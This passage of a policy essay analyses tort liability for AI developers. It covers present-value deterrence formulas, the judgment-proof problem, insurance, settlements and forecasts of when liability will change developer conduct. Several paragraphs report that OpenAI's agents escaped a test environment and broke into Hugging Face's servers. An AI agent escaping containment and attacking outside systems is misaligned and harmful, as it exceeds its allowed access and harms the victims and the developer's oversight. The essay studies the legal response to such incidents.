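Damage by AI agents has the best overall score, because no factor in the table clearly slows liability for it. Chatbot injuries score nearly as well. The main factor against them is the lack of a signature disease, the Federal Judicial Center's term for an illness that comes almost entirely from one product, as mesothelioma does from asbestos. Chat records partly make up for this. The parents of a teenager who died may have every message he exchanged with the chatbot, while Borel could not show whose asbestos dust had harmed him. The messages prove what the chatbot wrote, but not that he would have lived without it. By Gifford's reasoning, claims this large and this hard to prove should eventually push courts toward strict liability.

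The score for agents depends on who runs them. When a developer runs its own agent, as OpenAI did, the victim can find a defendant with money and records. If a small company runs an agent on somebody else's model, the victim may have to sue the model's developer instead, and that suit could fail. In an older case, the main maker of certain jaw implants went into liquidation, and a much richer company escaped liability by arguing that it had only supplied raw material. A developer could make a similar argument about a general-purpose model, though the argument would be weaker if the developer had helped build the agent.

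Claims from a large-scale disaster are relatively easy to group. The Federal Judicial Center treated air crashes, hotel fires and other single events separately because they had not caused the same procedural trouble as products sold over many years. But damages from a disaster could easily exceed what the responsible company is worth, and compensation would then depend on politics. After the 1976 swine flu vaccination program, for example, the money available for claims depended on budget limits set by Congress and the president.

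Courts deciding liability for such a disaster would also have to rely on precedents from smaller cases. If Graham is right that early rulings have a lasting influence, the first judges to hear such a case may apply rules that other courts wrote for cases about teenagers and chatbots.

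## How large and how soon liability must be to change a developer's conduct

A ruling that takes decades can still compensate victims, but it does little to prevent injuries in the meantime. A company deciding today whether to pay for a safeguard gives little weight to damages it may owe in 2046. How much it should spend to avoid liability depends on how likely it is to have to pay, how much and how soon.

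### When a precaution pays

For a company that cares only about money, a precaution is worth taking if

C < p × D ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here C is the cost of the precaution, p is how much the precaution lowers the chance of being held liable, D is the sum the company would have to pay, t is the number of years until payment, and r is the yearly discount rate. Later payments are discounted because the company can earn a return on the money while it waits. At a rate of 10%, $62 invested today grows to $100 in five years, so a $100 payment due then is worth about $62 now, and one due in twenty years is worth about $15.

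Suppose a $40 million safeguard would remove a 10% chance that an AI developer has to pay $1 billion. The expected payment is $100 million before discounting. At a discount rate of 10% a year, its present value is $62 million if the payment would come in five years, so the safeguard is worth buying. If the payment would come in twenty years, its present value is $15 million, and the safeguard costs more than it saves. The break-even delay is a little under ten years. An asbestos producer that had foreseen *Borel* in 1910, 63 years ahead, would have valued each dollar of future liability at a quarter of a cent.

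The delay in the formula starts when the company makes its decision, not when the technology is widely deployed. An asbestos producer making a decision in 1970 was only a few years from *Borel*. A fast-growing company with other profitable uses for its money can also have a discount rate much higher than 10%. At 30%, a payment due in five years is worth only 27% of its face value today.

Learned Hand's formula for negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, whoever would suffer it, but a company compares that cost with what it expects to pay for the harm. The two comparisons give the same answer only if the company expects to pay for all the harm it causes, and to pay soon.

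### Acting before the rule is settled

The formula requires only a chance of liability, so a company may respond long before courts settle the rule. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the threat of a long lawsuit can strongly influence a company. Even a defendant that wins pays its lawyers, and discovery may expose embarrassing documents to investors and customers.

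Insurance can make a company pay for liability risk years before a judgment, or even if none ever comes, because premiums are due every year. An insurer can also charge more if the company skips a precaution. In the 1980s, rising liability costs made insurance too expensive for many American towns, and some could not get it at all. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* (2025), an essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball, describes how towns removed diving boards from swimming pools and canceled recreation programs. Towns could make these cuts without having lost a lawsuit. Ball's point is that the cuts also made life duller.

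Reputation matters most when a company's own customers get hurt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that market forces reinforce liability for product accidents and small risks, but do much less to prevent catastrophic harm to outsiders. A parent who reads about a teenager's suicide can cancel a ChatGPT subscription, but if OpenAI's agents break into another company's servers, most ChatGPT users lose nothing and have little reason to leave.

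Competition makes precautions more expensive, because a developer that delays a model to test it may permanently lose customers to a rival. Trout notes that a developer must pay for safety research up front, while its competitors share in the benefits. A disaster at one company could also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident did, and the company responsible would bear only part of that loss. Managers who focus on this year's profits may ignore even a large payment that their successors would have to make.

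Overconfidence further weakens the deterrent effect of liability, because a company has to estimate its own chance of being held liable. If five developers assess the danger of similar models and some underestimate it, the one with the lowest estimate will be the most eager to release. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

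### What the Meta settlement costs

The guaranteed part of Meta's settlement with the states costs it an average of about 0.6% of its 2025 revenue each year. The conditional part would raise that to 0.9%. Hong (2026) calculates in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement* that the main agreement equals 1.17% of Meta's market value.

Meta recorded the cost all at once. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports a charge of $9.89 billion, roughly the present value of ten equal yearly payments totaling $12.7 billion at a 5% discount rate. Without the charge, operating profit would have risen by about 11%. Meta's capital spending in the same quarter was $34.9 billion, so the charge was less than one month of capital spending.

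Meta's shares closed about 1% higher on the day of the settlement, according to Ortutay, perhaps because investors had feared a larger loss. The states at trial were seeking roughly $200 billion. By the formula, a company that sees more than about a 6% chance of losing $200 billion does better to pay $12.7 billion for certain. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports a new $25 billion ruling in New Mexico, which did not join the settlement. If the ruling stands, it will cost Meta more than the settlement with the 48 other states.

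Deterrence depends on how the payment compares with the cost of the precaution, whereas these comparisons show only whether Meta can afford the settlement. The table shows how large a payment would have to be to justify each of three precautions, if each removed a 20% chance of liability and the discount rate were 10%. The precaution costs are invented but meant to be the right order of magnitude for a leading AI developer.

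| Precaution | Cost | Payment needed if due in 5 years | Payment needed if due in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | $50 million | $0.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Monitoring of all AI agents | $500 million | $4 billion | $17 billion |
| Three-month delay of a leading model | $4 billion | $32 billion | $135 billion |

On these assumptions, a payment in five years of $1.5 billion, the amount Anthropic agreed to pay authors, would justify parental controls but not the monitoring. A payment of $12.7 billion would justify the monitoring but not the delay. Liability on the scale seen so far is therefore probably enough to make a developer add safeguards to a product. A developer would hold back a leading model only if the likely payment were in the tens of billions of dollars, or the chance of paying were much higher than 20%.

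### Harm larger than the company

Liability deters a developer only up to the amount the developer could pay. Suppose a developer could pay $30 billion before going bankrupt, and its next model has a 1% chance of causing a cyberattack that does $300 billion in damage. The expected harm is $3 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only 1% of $30 billion, or $300 million. It would therefore reject a $1 billion precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would prevent $3 billion in expected harm. Its expected payment would still be $300 million if the attack could do $3 trillion in damage.

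Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Steven Shavell wrote the standard analysis of it. The problem also distorts a company's choice of precautions. A measure that would reduce the damage from $300 billion to $100 billion is worth nothing to this developer, which would go bankrupt either way.

Van der Merwe and colleagues put the most a company can pay at its capitalization, but the real limit may be lower because much of a young developer's market value consists of expected future sales, which a disaster could wipe out. Trout asks whether the leading developers could pay even $20 billion or so. Judges may also refuse to impose "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability, even if the company could pay. Nobody would be left to sue if AI caused human extinction.

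### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for uninsurable risks in advance, through suits over smaller accidents. Under his proposal, as Trout explains in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), courts would add punitive damages when a developer caused a harm that tends to accompany such a risk.

Suppose a careless way of testing AI agents has a 10% chance of causing a minor break-in and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million. If courts added $1 billion in punitive damages after every minor break-in, the developer's expected payment would rise by the same $100 million, and the developer could pay the $1 billion.

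Weil's proposal would cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, but a jury would have to estimate how likely the same carelessness was to end in catastrophe, and no data exist for such an estimate. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the right award would be ten times as large. Trout objects that such awards would be too noisy a signal for developers to act on, that they might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that some catastrophes may happen without smaller accidents as a warning.

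Trout would prefer the government to insure the risks that private insurers can't, and to charge developers according to the danger they create. Officials would have to estimate the same unknown probabilities as a jury. But every developer would pay before any accident, so the fees would avoid both the delay and the need for a warning.

### Negligence and the incentive not to look

Under a negligence rule, developers pay for ordinary accidents only when they were careless. Much of the scholarship on AI favors other rules, such as strict liability, but Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a qualified defense of negligence. Negligence covers things a developer does without selling a product, such as running a model internally or storing it where thieves can copy it. It also takes account of benefits to other people. A developer that paid for all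 the harm its models did, but collected only part of the benefit, might hold back a model that did more good than harm.

Ramakrishnan would expand negligence in two ways. Developers would owe a duty to prevent financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. If a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, a jury could hear the case without further evidence of carelessness. Both changes would help a company whose servers an AI agent had attacked, the first because the company's losses are mainly financial and the second because most of the evidence is in the developer's files.

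Ramakrishnan concedes that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating dangers, because plaintiffs can use the findings against them, as California is doing with OpenAI's safety reports. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate, treat an investigation as evidence of care, or impose strict liability for some risks. Requiring investigation is the most dependable option because it does not rely on developers guessing how a future jury will view their records.

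### Whether insurers would make developers careful

Compulsory insurance could reduce both the delay and the judgment-proof problem. Congress set up such a system for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar one for AI, in which the developer alone would be strictly liable for a catastrophe, up to a cap. The cap would make the risk insurable, and it would favor developers less than it seems to, because bankruptcy already limits what they pay.

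Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two of the researchers who found that lawyers keep breach investigations out of writing, argued in 2025 that cybersecurity shows the limits of relying on liability and insurance for AI safety. Trout acknowledged in a 2025 article that, as critics of such schemes point out, insurers have underpriced policies to win customers, rewarded policyholders for ticking boxes and even encouraged them to hide information. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay.

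Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the research, thinks a single specialist insurer could do better if it covered only catastrophes and, ideally, was owned by the developers it insured. The law would have to require this insurance and stop developers from using their own subsidiaries as insurers. Without competitors, the insurer would have no reason to underprice, but if developers owned it, it might hesitate to be strict with them. The record of car insurance is not very reassuring either, because Lewis knew of no reliable evidence that compensation laws had reduced accidents.

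### The case against more liability

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) objects mainly to holding developers liable for what their users do. It compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, since fraud victims cannot sue the phone company. It also argues that almost any misuse of AI is foreseeable, because almost any act involves intelligence. But Ball accepts that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped during testing and defrauded people. A year later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

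Ball also thinks juries are too unpredictable. In one suit over the weedkiller Roundup, a jury awarded $289 million, which appeals reduced to $21 million. The manufacturer has paid more than $10 billion over Roundup, although the Environmental Protection Agency considers it unlikely to cause cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified its main ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015, which Ball does not mention. His general worry is still sound, because if juries punish careful and careless companies alike, a precaution barely lowers the chance of liability, and the only way to avoid paying is not to sell the product.

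Under Ball's alternative, government-licensed private bodies would certify developers that met their safety standards. Certification would protect them from suits over misuse, which would reward precautions immediately. However, van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such protection reduces the incentive to do more than the standards require.

In Hyperdimensional, Ball suggests that developers and their business customers could divide most risks by contract, with AI systems negotiating the terms. A reader replied that this does nothing for people who have no contract with the developer. Ball does not expect contracts to cover catastrophes, and he thinks liability alone does little to prevent them because managers tend not to think about such extreme risks.

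Dickinson, who would leave AI mostly to judges, uses elevators to show what can go wrong when legislatures write rules for one technology. Courts already required elevator makers and owners to take reasonable care, yet legislatures added rules on rope strength, and many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that traveled faster than 200 feet per minute. Rules that specific soon look silly, but the argument is weaker against a statute that only settles a general question, such as whether software is a product. Waiting for courts to answer that question weakens deterrence, because at a 10% discount rate a payment due in five years deters about four times as much as the same payment due in twenty.

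### Liability as a supplement to regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues call tort law's role "important, albeit subsidiary", and say they would probably choose regulation over it if they could have only one. A regulator can require a precaution before anyone is hurt, regardless of how much the company could pay in damages. The requirement also binds rivals, so a developer does not fall behind them by being careful.

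Regulators also miss dangers and may grow too close to the companies they oversee. Lawsuits go before many different judges and juries, who are harder for an industry to influence, and can address dangers that regulators did not anticipate. The history of car safety supports using both regulation and lawsuits. Federal standards bound every carmaker while courts still disagreed about crash design, but it took a lawsuit to uncover the Chevrolet Cobalt's ignition defect.

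## A forecast for AI from the past lags

The sooner AI developers expect liability, the more it influences them, so it matters when liability arrives. The five past technologies give a rough estimate of that date, but only if the event is defined precisely enough that people could later agree whether it had happened.

### Two events to forecast

One event is a major change in conduct by a leading AI developer, meaning one of the five with the most capable models at the time. The developer must change how it trains or safeguards a model, or delay, restrict or withdraw a release. The change must cost at least $100 million in spending or lost revenue, or hold back the developer's best model for at least a month. A judgment, settlement, sworn testimony or company document must also identify liability as a main reason.

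Nothing clearly met this definition by early December 2026. OpenAI has not attributed ChatGPT's parental controls to lawsuits. Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy pirated files, but not to change or withdraw a model. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats with minors, but it is not a leading developer.

The other event is a settled rule on when developers pay for injuries their models cause. The test for whether the rule is settled is the same as in the past cases.

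### Counting from deployment

If we treat AI as exchangeable with the five past technologies, ignoring everything else we know about it, its lag is equally likely to hold any rank among the six, from shortest to longest. AI's lag therefore has a one-in-six chance of being shorter than all five known lags, a one-in-six chance of falling in each of the four gaps between them, and a one-in-six chance of being longer than all five.

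The table applies this to costly changes, counting from November 2022 for AI. For social media, it uses the Meta settlement, because removing Snapchat's speed filter cost Snap little.

| Past case | Change | Lag in years | Same lag for AI | Chance that AI has changed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalkon Shield | Offer to pay for removals | 13 | 2035 | 1 in 6 |
| Social media | Meta settlement | 22 | 2044 | 2 in 6 |
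| Data breaches | Equifax's security spending | 24 | 2046 | 3 in 6 |
| Asbestos | Removal from many products | about 68 | 2090 | 4 in 6 |
| Carmakers | Pinto recall | 82 | 2104 | 5 in 6 |

The chance of a costly change therefore reaches 50% in 2046. AI has already gone four years without one, but this does not alter the odds, because all five past technologies also went more than four years without one.

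It is harder to forecast when AI will have a settled liability rule, because data breaches and social media still lack one. A settled rule took 18 years for the Dalkon Shield, about 75 for asbestos and about 90 for cars. Data breaches have gone more than 31 years without one, and social media more than 22. AI has a one-in-six chance of a settled rule by 2040. The chance reaches 50% no earlier than 2053, and possibly not until 2112 if data breaches and social media turn out to take longer than cars did.

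### Counting from the first lasting ruling

The past lags differ mostly in how long plaintiffs waited for a lasting ruling, from 13 years for the Dalkon Shield to 72 for how well cars protect people in crashes. A costly change then followed within ten years. If courts have already issued the lasting ruling for AI, most of the uncertainty about the length of its lag is resolved.

The best candidate for a comparable AI ruling is *Garcia*, from May 2025. A.H. Robins offered to pay for removals of the Dalkon Shield in the same year as the *Palmer* ruling, so its interval was about zero. AI has already gone a year and a half since *Garcia* without a costly change, so its interval can no longer be as short as Robins's. The other four intervals leave five gaps, counting those below the shortest and above the longest, and AI's interval has a one-in-five chance of falling into each.

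| Past case | From ruling to change | Interval in years | Same interval for AI | Chance that AI has changed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | *Borel*, 1973, to the late 1970s | about 5 | 2030 | 1 in 5 |
| Social media | *Lemmon*, 2021, to 2026 | 5 | 2030 | 2 in 5 |
| Data breaches | *Hannaford*, 2011, to 2019 | 8 | 2033 | 3 in 5 |
| Carmakers | *Larsen*, 1968, to 1978 | 10 | 2035 | 4 in 5 |

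The chance of a ruling now reaches 50% between 2030 and 2033, roughly fifteen years earlier than when counting from deployment. By the same method, the chance of a settled rule reaches 50% between 2037 and 2042. Going from a ruling to a settled rule took 5 years for the Dalkon Shield, about 12 for asbestos and about 17 for carmakers. Data breaches still have no settled rule after 15 years, and social media has none after 5.

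This forecast depends on *Garcia*, in which a trial judge refused to dismiss a suit that later settled. If higher courts reject or ignore that decision, AI does not yet have a lasting ruling. Judging by the five past waits for one, the odds of AI getting it would not reach 50% until 2039.

### How far the dates move

The next table shows when the chance of a costly change reaches 50% under different assumptions. Where it lists two years, the date falls between them.

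| Change to the calculation | Counting from deployment | Counting from *Garcia* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2046 | 2030–2033 |
| Start cars in 1912, data breaches in 2003 and social media in 2010 | 2038 | 2030–2033 |
| Use Snapchat's speed filter for social media | 2046 | 2033 |
| Forecast a settled rule instead | 2053–2112 | 2037–2042 |
| Leave out the Dalkon Shield | 2046–2090 | 2030–2033 |
| Leave out social media | 2046–2090 | 2033 |
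| Leave out data breaches | 2044–2090 | 2030 |
| Leave out asbestos | 2044–2046 | 2033 |
| Leave out carmakers | 2044–2046 | 2030 |

The forecast counted from deployment is fragile. If we drop any one of the three most recent cases, the even-odds date could fall anywhere in a span of more than forty years, because no past lag is between 24 and 68 years. Dating AI's deployment from the spread of agents in about 2025 would also move every date in that column three years later.

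The count from *Garcia* looks much steadier, but partly because of which rulings were chosen as starting points. The interval for carmakers is 10 years from *Larsen* but 62 from *MacPherson*. *Larsen* is the better choice because the Pinto recall concerned a car's design in a crash, but using *MacPherson* would move the date when the odds reach four in five from 2035 to 2087. If an appeals court issues the first lasting ruling on AI in 2030, the date for even odds of a costly change moves to 2035.

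### Problems with the five cases

Most of the past cases would not meet the definition of a costly change used for AI. Robins paid to remove a device it had stopped selling a decade earlier. Regulators were also pressing Ford and the asbestos producers, and Equifax would have spent some of its money on security anyway. Only the Meta settlement clearly qualifies. The lags before a change that liability demonstrably caused may therefore be longer than those in the tables.

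The five cases are also closer to two related groups than to five independent tests of the method. Crash design, asbestos and the Dalkon Shield all reached the courts in the 1960s and 1970s, as strict products liability was spreading, and that change in the law sped up all three. Data breaches and social media both involved the internet, the same system for grouping federal suits and often the same kinds of law firm. AI is more like the two digital cases, which is a reason to give the lags of 22 and 24 years more weight than those of 68 and 82.

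The most serious problem is that liability law eventually formed in all five cases, which is largely why they are famous. To correct for this, a forecaster can add technologies for which Congress capped or barred liability.

### Nuclear power, vaccines and firearms

Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability in 1957, the year the first full-scale American commercial nuclear power station started up. It limited liability for childhood vaccines much later, in 1986, after lawsuits had raised fears that manufacturers would stop making them. The Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the 1986 statute bars suits over a vaccine's design. In 2005 Congress barred most suits against gun manufacturers and dealers over crimes other people commit with their products.

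Treating these three as technologies where liability never forces a costly change gives the following results.

| By the end of | From deployment: five cases | With the three added | From *Garcia*: five cases | With the three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | less than 17% | less than 11% | 40% | 25% |
| 2035 | 17% | 11% | 80% | 50% |
| 2046 | 50% | 33% | more than 80% | more than 50% |

The date of even odds moves from 2046 to between 2090 and 2104 if we count from deployment, but only to 2035 if we count from *Garcia*. The 2035 date is probably too pessimistic. Nuclear power got its liability cap before any plaintiff had a ruling to build on, so it hardly belongs in a count that starts from a ruling.

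Liability can still come after Congress shields an industry from lawsuits, so "never" is also too strong a forecast. In 2000, Smith & Wesson agreed to fit safety locks and change how it sold guns while facing suits from many cities. Gun owners boycotted the company, and the agreement largely lapsed. In 2005, Congress barred most such suits. The gun manufacturer Remington's insurers still paid $73 million in 2022 to families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Section 230 likewise protected social media companies for decades before plaintiffs found a way around it.

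Vaccines and firearms suggest a different risk for AI. Congress limited liability in both industries because lawsuits had started to threaten them. An AI developer might make one costly change under pressure from lawsuits and then get immunity. The settled rule would then be that the developer does not have to pay damages.

### Published forecasts

Few people have published numerical forecasts of AI liability, and most of those forecasts are hard to use. The one that comes closest to predicting a settled rule is on Manifold, where people bet play money. *Will the US establish a clear AI developer liability framework* gave a 39% chance that the United States would clarify developers' liability for concrete harms by 2028, but only six people had traded on it. The figure looks too high, given how few AI laws Congress has passed.

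A forecast with many participants can still mislead if it asks about the wrong event. The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether a US court would order a company to pay at least $100 million over its training data before 2026. Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2023) shows that 60 forecasters put the probability at 10%. In a later version, Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2025), 104 forecasters put it at 15.5% on October 30, 2025, almost two months after Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. They presumably thought that a settlement still awaiting final approval was not a court order. Most large liability payments come from settlements, so a forecast that excludes them will miss most of the payments it is meant to track.

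The opposite mistake is to use criteria so loose that a case the defendant won can meet them. Manifold's *Will an AI provider be sued due to the actions taken* required only a serious case that was resolved by the end of 2025. One commenter argued that *Walters* qualified, even though OpenAI won.

AI Standard of Care's *AI Liability in 2026*, an unsigned list of ten predictions, predicted with "very high" confidence that there would be a verdict of at least $1 million for professional negligence in using AI by the end of 2026. The best-known verdicts do not fit that prediction, because the 2025 jury verdict against Tesla concerned a car and the $6 million award against Meta and YouTube concerned social media.

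Commentators who give no numerical forecasts disagree about how quickly AI liability law will form. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* suggests that *Raine* alone could set a precedent if the parents take it to a verdict. The precedent would have to come from an appeal, however, which would take longer. AEI's *Suicides, settlements and unresolved chatbot issues* expects litigation to continue for a long time, partly because many law firms are building practices around these suits.

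The best forecasts concern large-scale harm, which has to happen before anyone can sue over it. In May and June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. Multiplying each group's two figures gives a chance of roughly 31% to 35% by 2035.

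Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* puts the chance much higher, at 71% by 2030. Its threshold is far lower for financial losses, at $1 billion, but higher for deaths, at 100. Only about 70 people had traded on it.

Regulators may act before liability leads to a costly change. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The estimates from *Garcia* give a 25% to 40% chance that liability will cause a costly change by then. If a restriction comes first, it will also be harder to show that liability caused any later change.

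### Ranges for three kinds of harm

AI differs from the past cases in ways that mostly shorten the lags for chatbots and agents. The ranges below are based on the calculations, adjusted by judgment. Each event has about a one-in-six chance of coming before the early date in its range, and about the same chance of coming after the late date or never.

| Kind of harm | Event | Early date | Even odds | Late date |
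|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot injuries | Costly change | 2029 | 2032 | 2046 |
| Chatbot injuries | Settled rule | 2033 | 2041 | 2060s |
| Damage by agents | Costly change | 2029 | 2034 | 2050 |
| Damage by agents | Settled rule | 2034 | 2044 | 2060s |
| Large-scale harm | Costly change | about 2038 | after 2055 | never |

Counting from *Garcia*, the forecast for chatbots reaches even odds between 2030 and 2033, or in 2035 if the three technologies whose liability was capped or barred are included. The suits by state attorneys general are the main reason to favor the early end of that range. The states' case against Meta took just under three years from filing to settlement. If the October 2026 suits against OpenAI moved at the same speed, they would end in the second half of 2029.

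Private claims are also increasing. Frances and Pierre (2026) counted at least 10 known suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025, involving six adults and four minors. AInauten's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, summarizing a report by the news site Futurism, later reported more than 50 against OpenAI alone. Thirty of those accuse the company of aiding a school shooter, so the increase partly reflects one event with many victims.

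Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* treats the March 2026 verdicts against Meta as a guide to the insurer Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI. The late date for chatbots remains 2046 because the *Garcia* ruling may not last and OpenAI can afford to settle many suits for money alone.

Claims over damage by agents face fewer obstacles than chatbot claims but started later. California sued over the Hugging Face attack only in November 2026, and no court has issued a lasting ruling. If one comes in 2029 and a costly change follows after the typical five years, that change would come in 2034. The early estimate is still 2029, because California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and the company could agree to some of them in a settlement.

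The estimate for large-scale harm is based on the survey of experts. It assumes that after two-thirds of such events, liability would lead a developer to make a costly change within five years, and that the rest would end in bankruptcy, a cap on damages or a new regulation instead. The chance of a change by 2040 is then 62% × 50% × two-thirds, or about 21%, and by 2055 it is about 41%. The two-thirds is a guess, but even if every event led to a change, the chance by 2040 would be 31%. The estimate ignores the possibility that suits over smaller accidents might also make developers more careful about disasters. No past case helps much in predicting when a rule for such harm would be settled.

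The dates for a settled rule are the least reliable in the table, because neither of the two digital technologies has a settled rule yet. A federal statute could make them a decade earlier. European law might also settle sooner, since the EU has already voted to treat software as a product. A developer that changed a model to satisfy European courts would probably sell the same model in the United States.

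### Whether liability can keep up with AI

AI is improving much faster than lawsuits move. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled human would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the length doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

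The Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025. At METR's rate, the length of task that models can handle has grown nearly twentyfold since then, while the case still has no reported trial date. Extending that trend to 2032 would be unreliable, because five more years of it would multiply the length about 100,000 times. But even if progress slowed greatly, the first appeals court to rule on a chatbot death would be judging a model its developer had long since replaced, as OpenAI has already replaced GPT-4o.

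Some forecasters expect the most important change within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They rely partly on a METR estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If they are right, even the early dates in the table come two years too late to influence how developers handle that transition.

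There are good reasons to doubt that AI will change things so quickly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites figures from inside OpenAI and Google that suggest models handle far shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the task length projected from METR's trend is 33 times the length measured at OpenAI and 41 times the length measured at Google. METR's own tests also point to weak judgment. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

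Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly but argue that people and organizations will determine how quickly AI affects society. A hospital or bank takes years to reorganize its work around a new tool. If they are right, many of the injuries will spread only as fast as adoption, and courts will have more time than METR's trend suggests. Liability also slows adoption, because a hospital that expects to pay for a model's mistakes will introduce it more carefully.

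This argument is convincing for harms that depend on customers using a product in their work, but weaker for chatbots, which people adopted very quickly. It does not apply to what developers do with their own models before release, because no customer has to adopt anything first. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, and the automation of AI research would also begin inside the companies. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026) argued that liability gives companies a reason to look for dangers before they release a model, and that lawsuits are a key near-term route while federal legislation moves slowly. For dangers inside a developer's own systems, that incentive would have to work before release, and probably before any court had ruled on a similar case.
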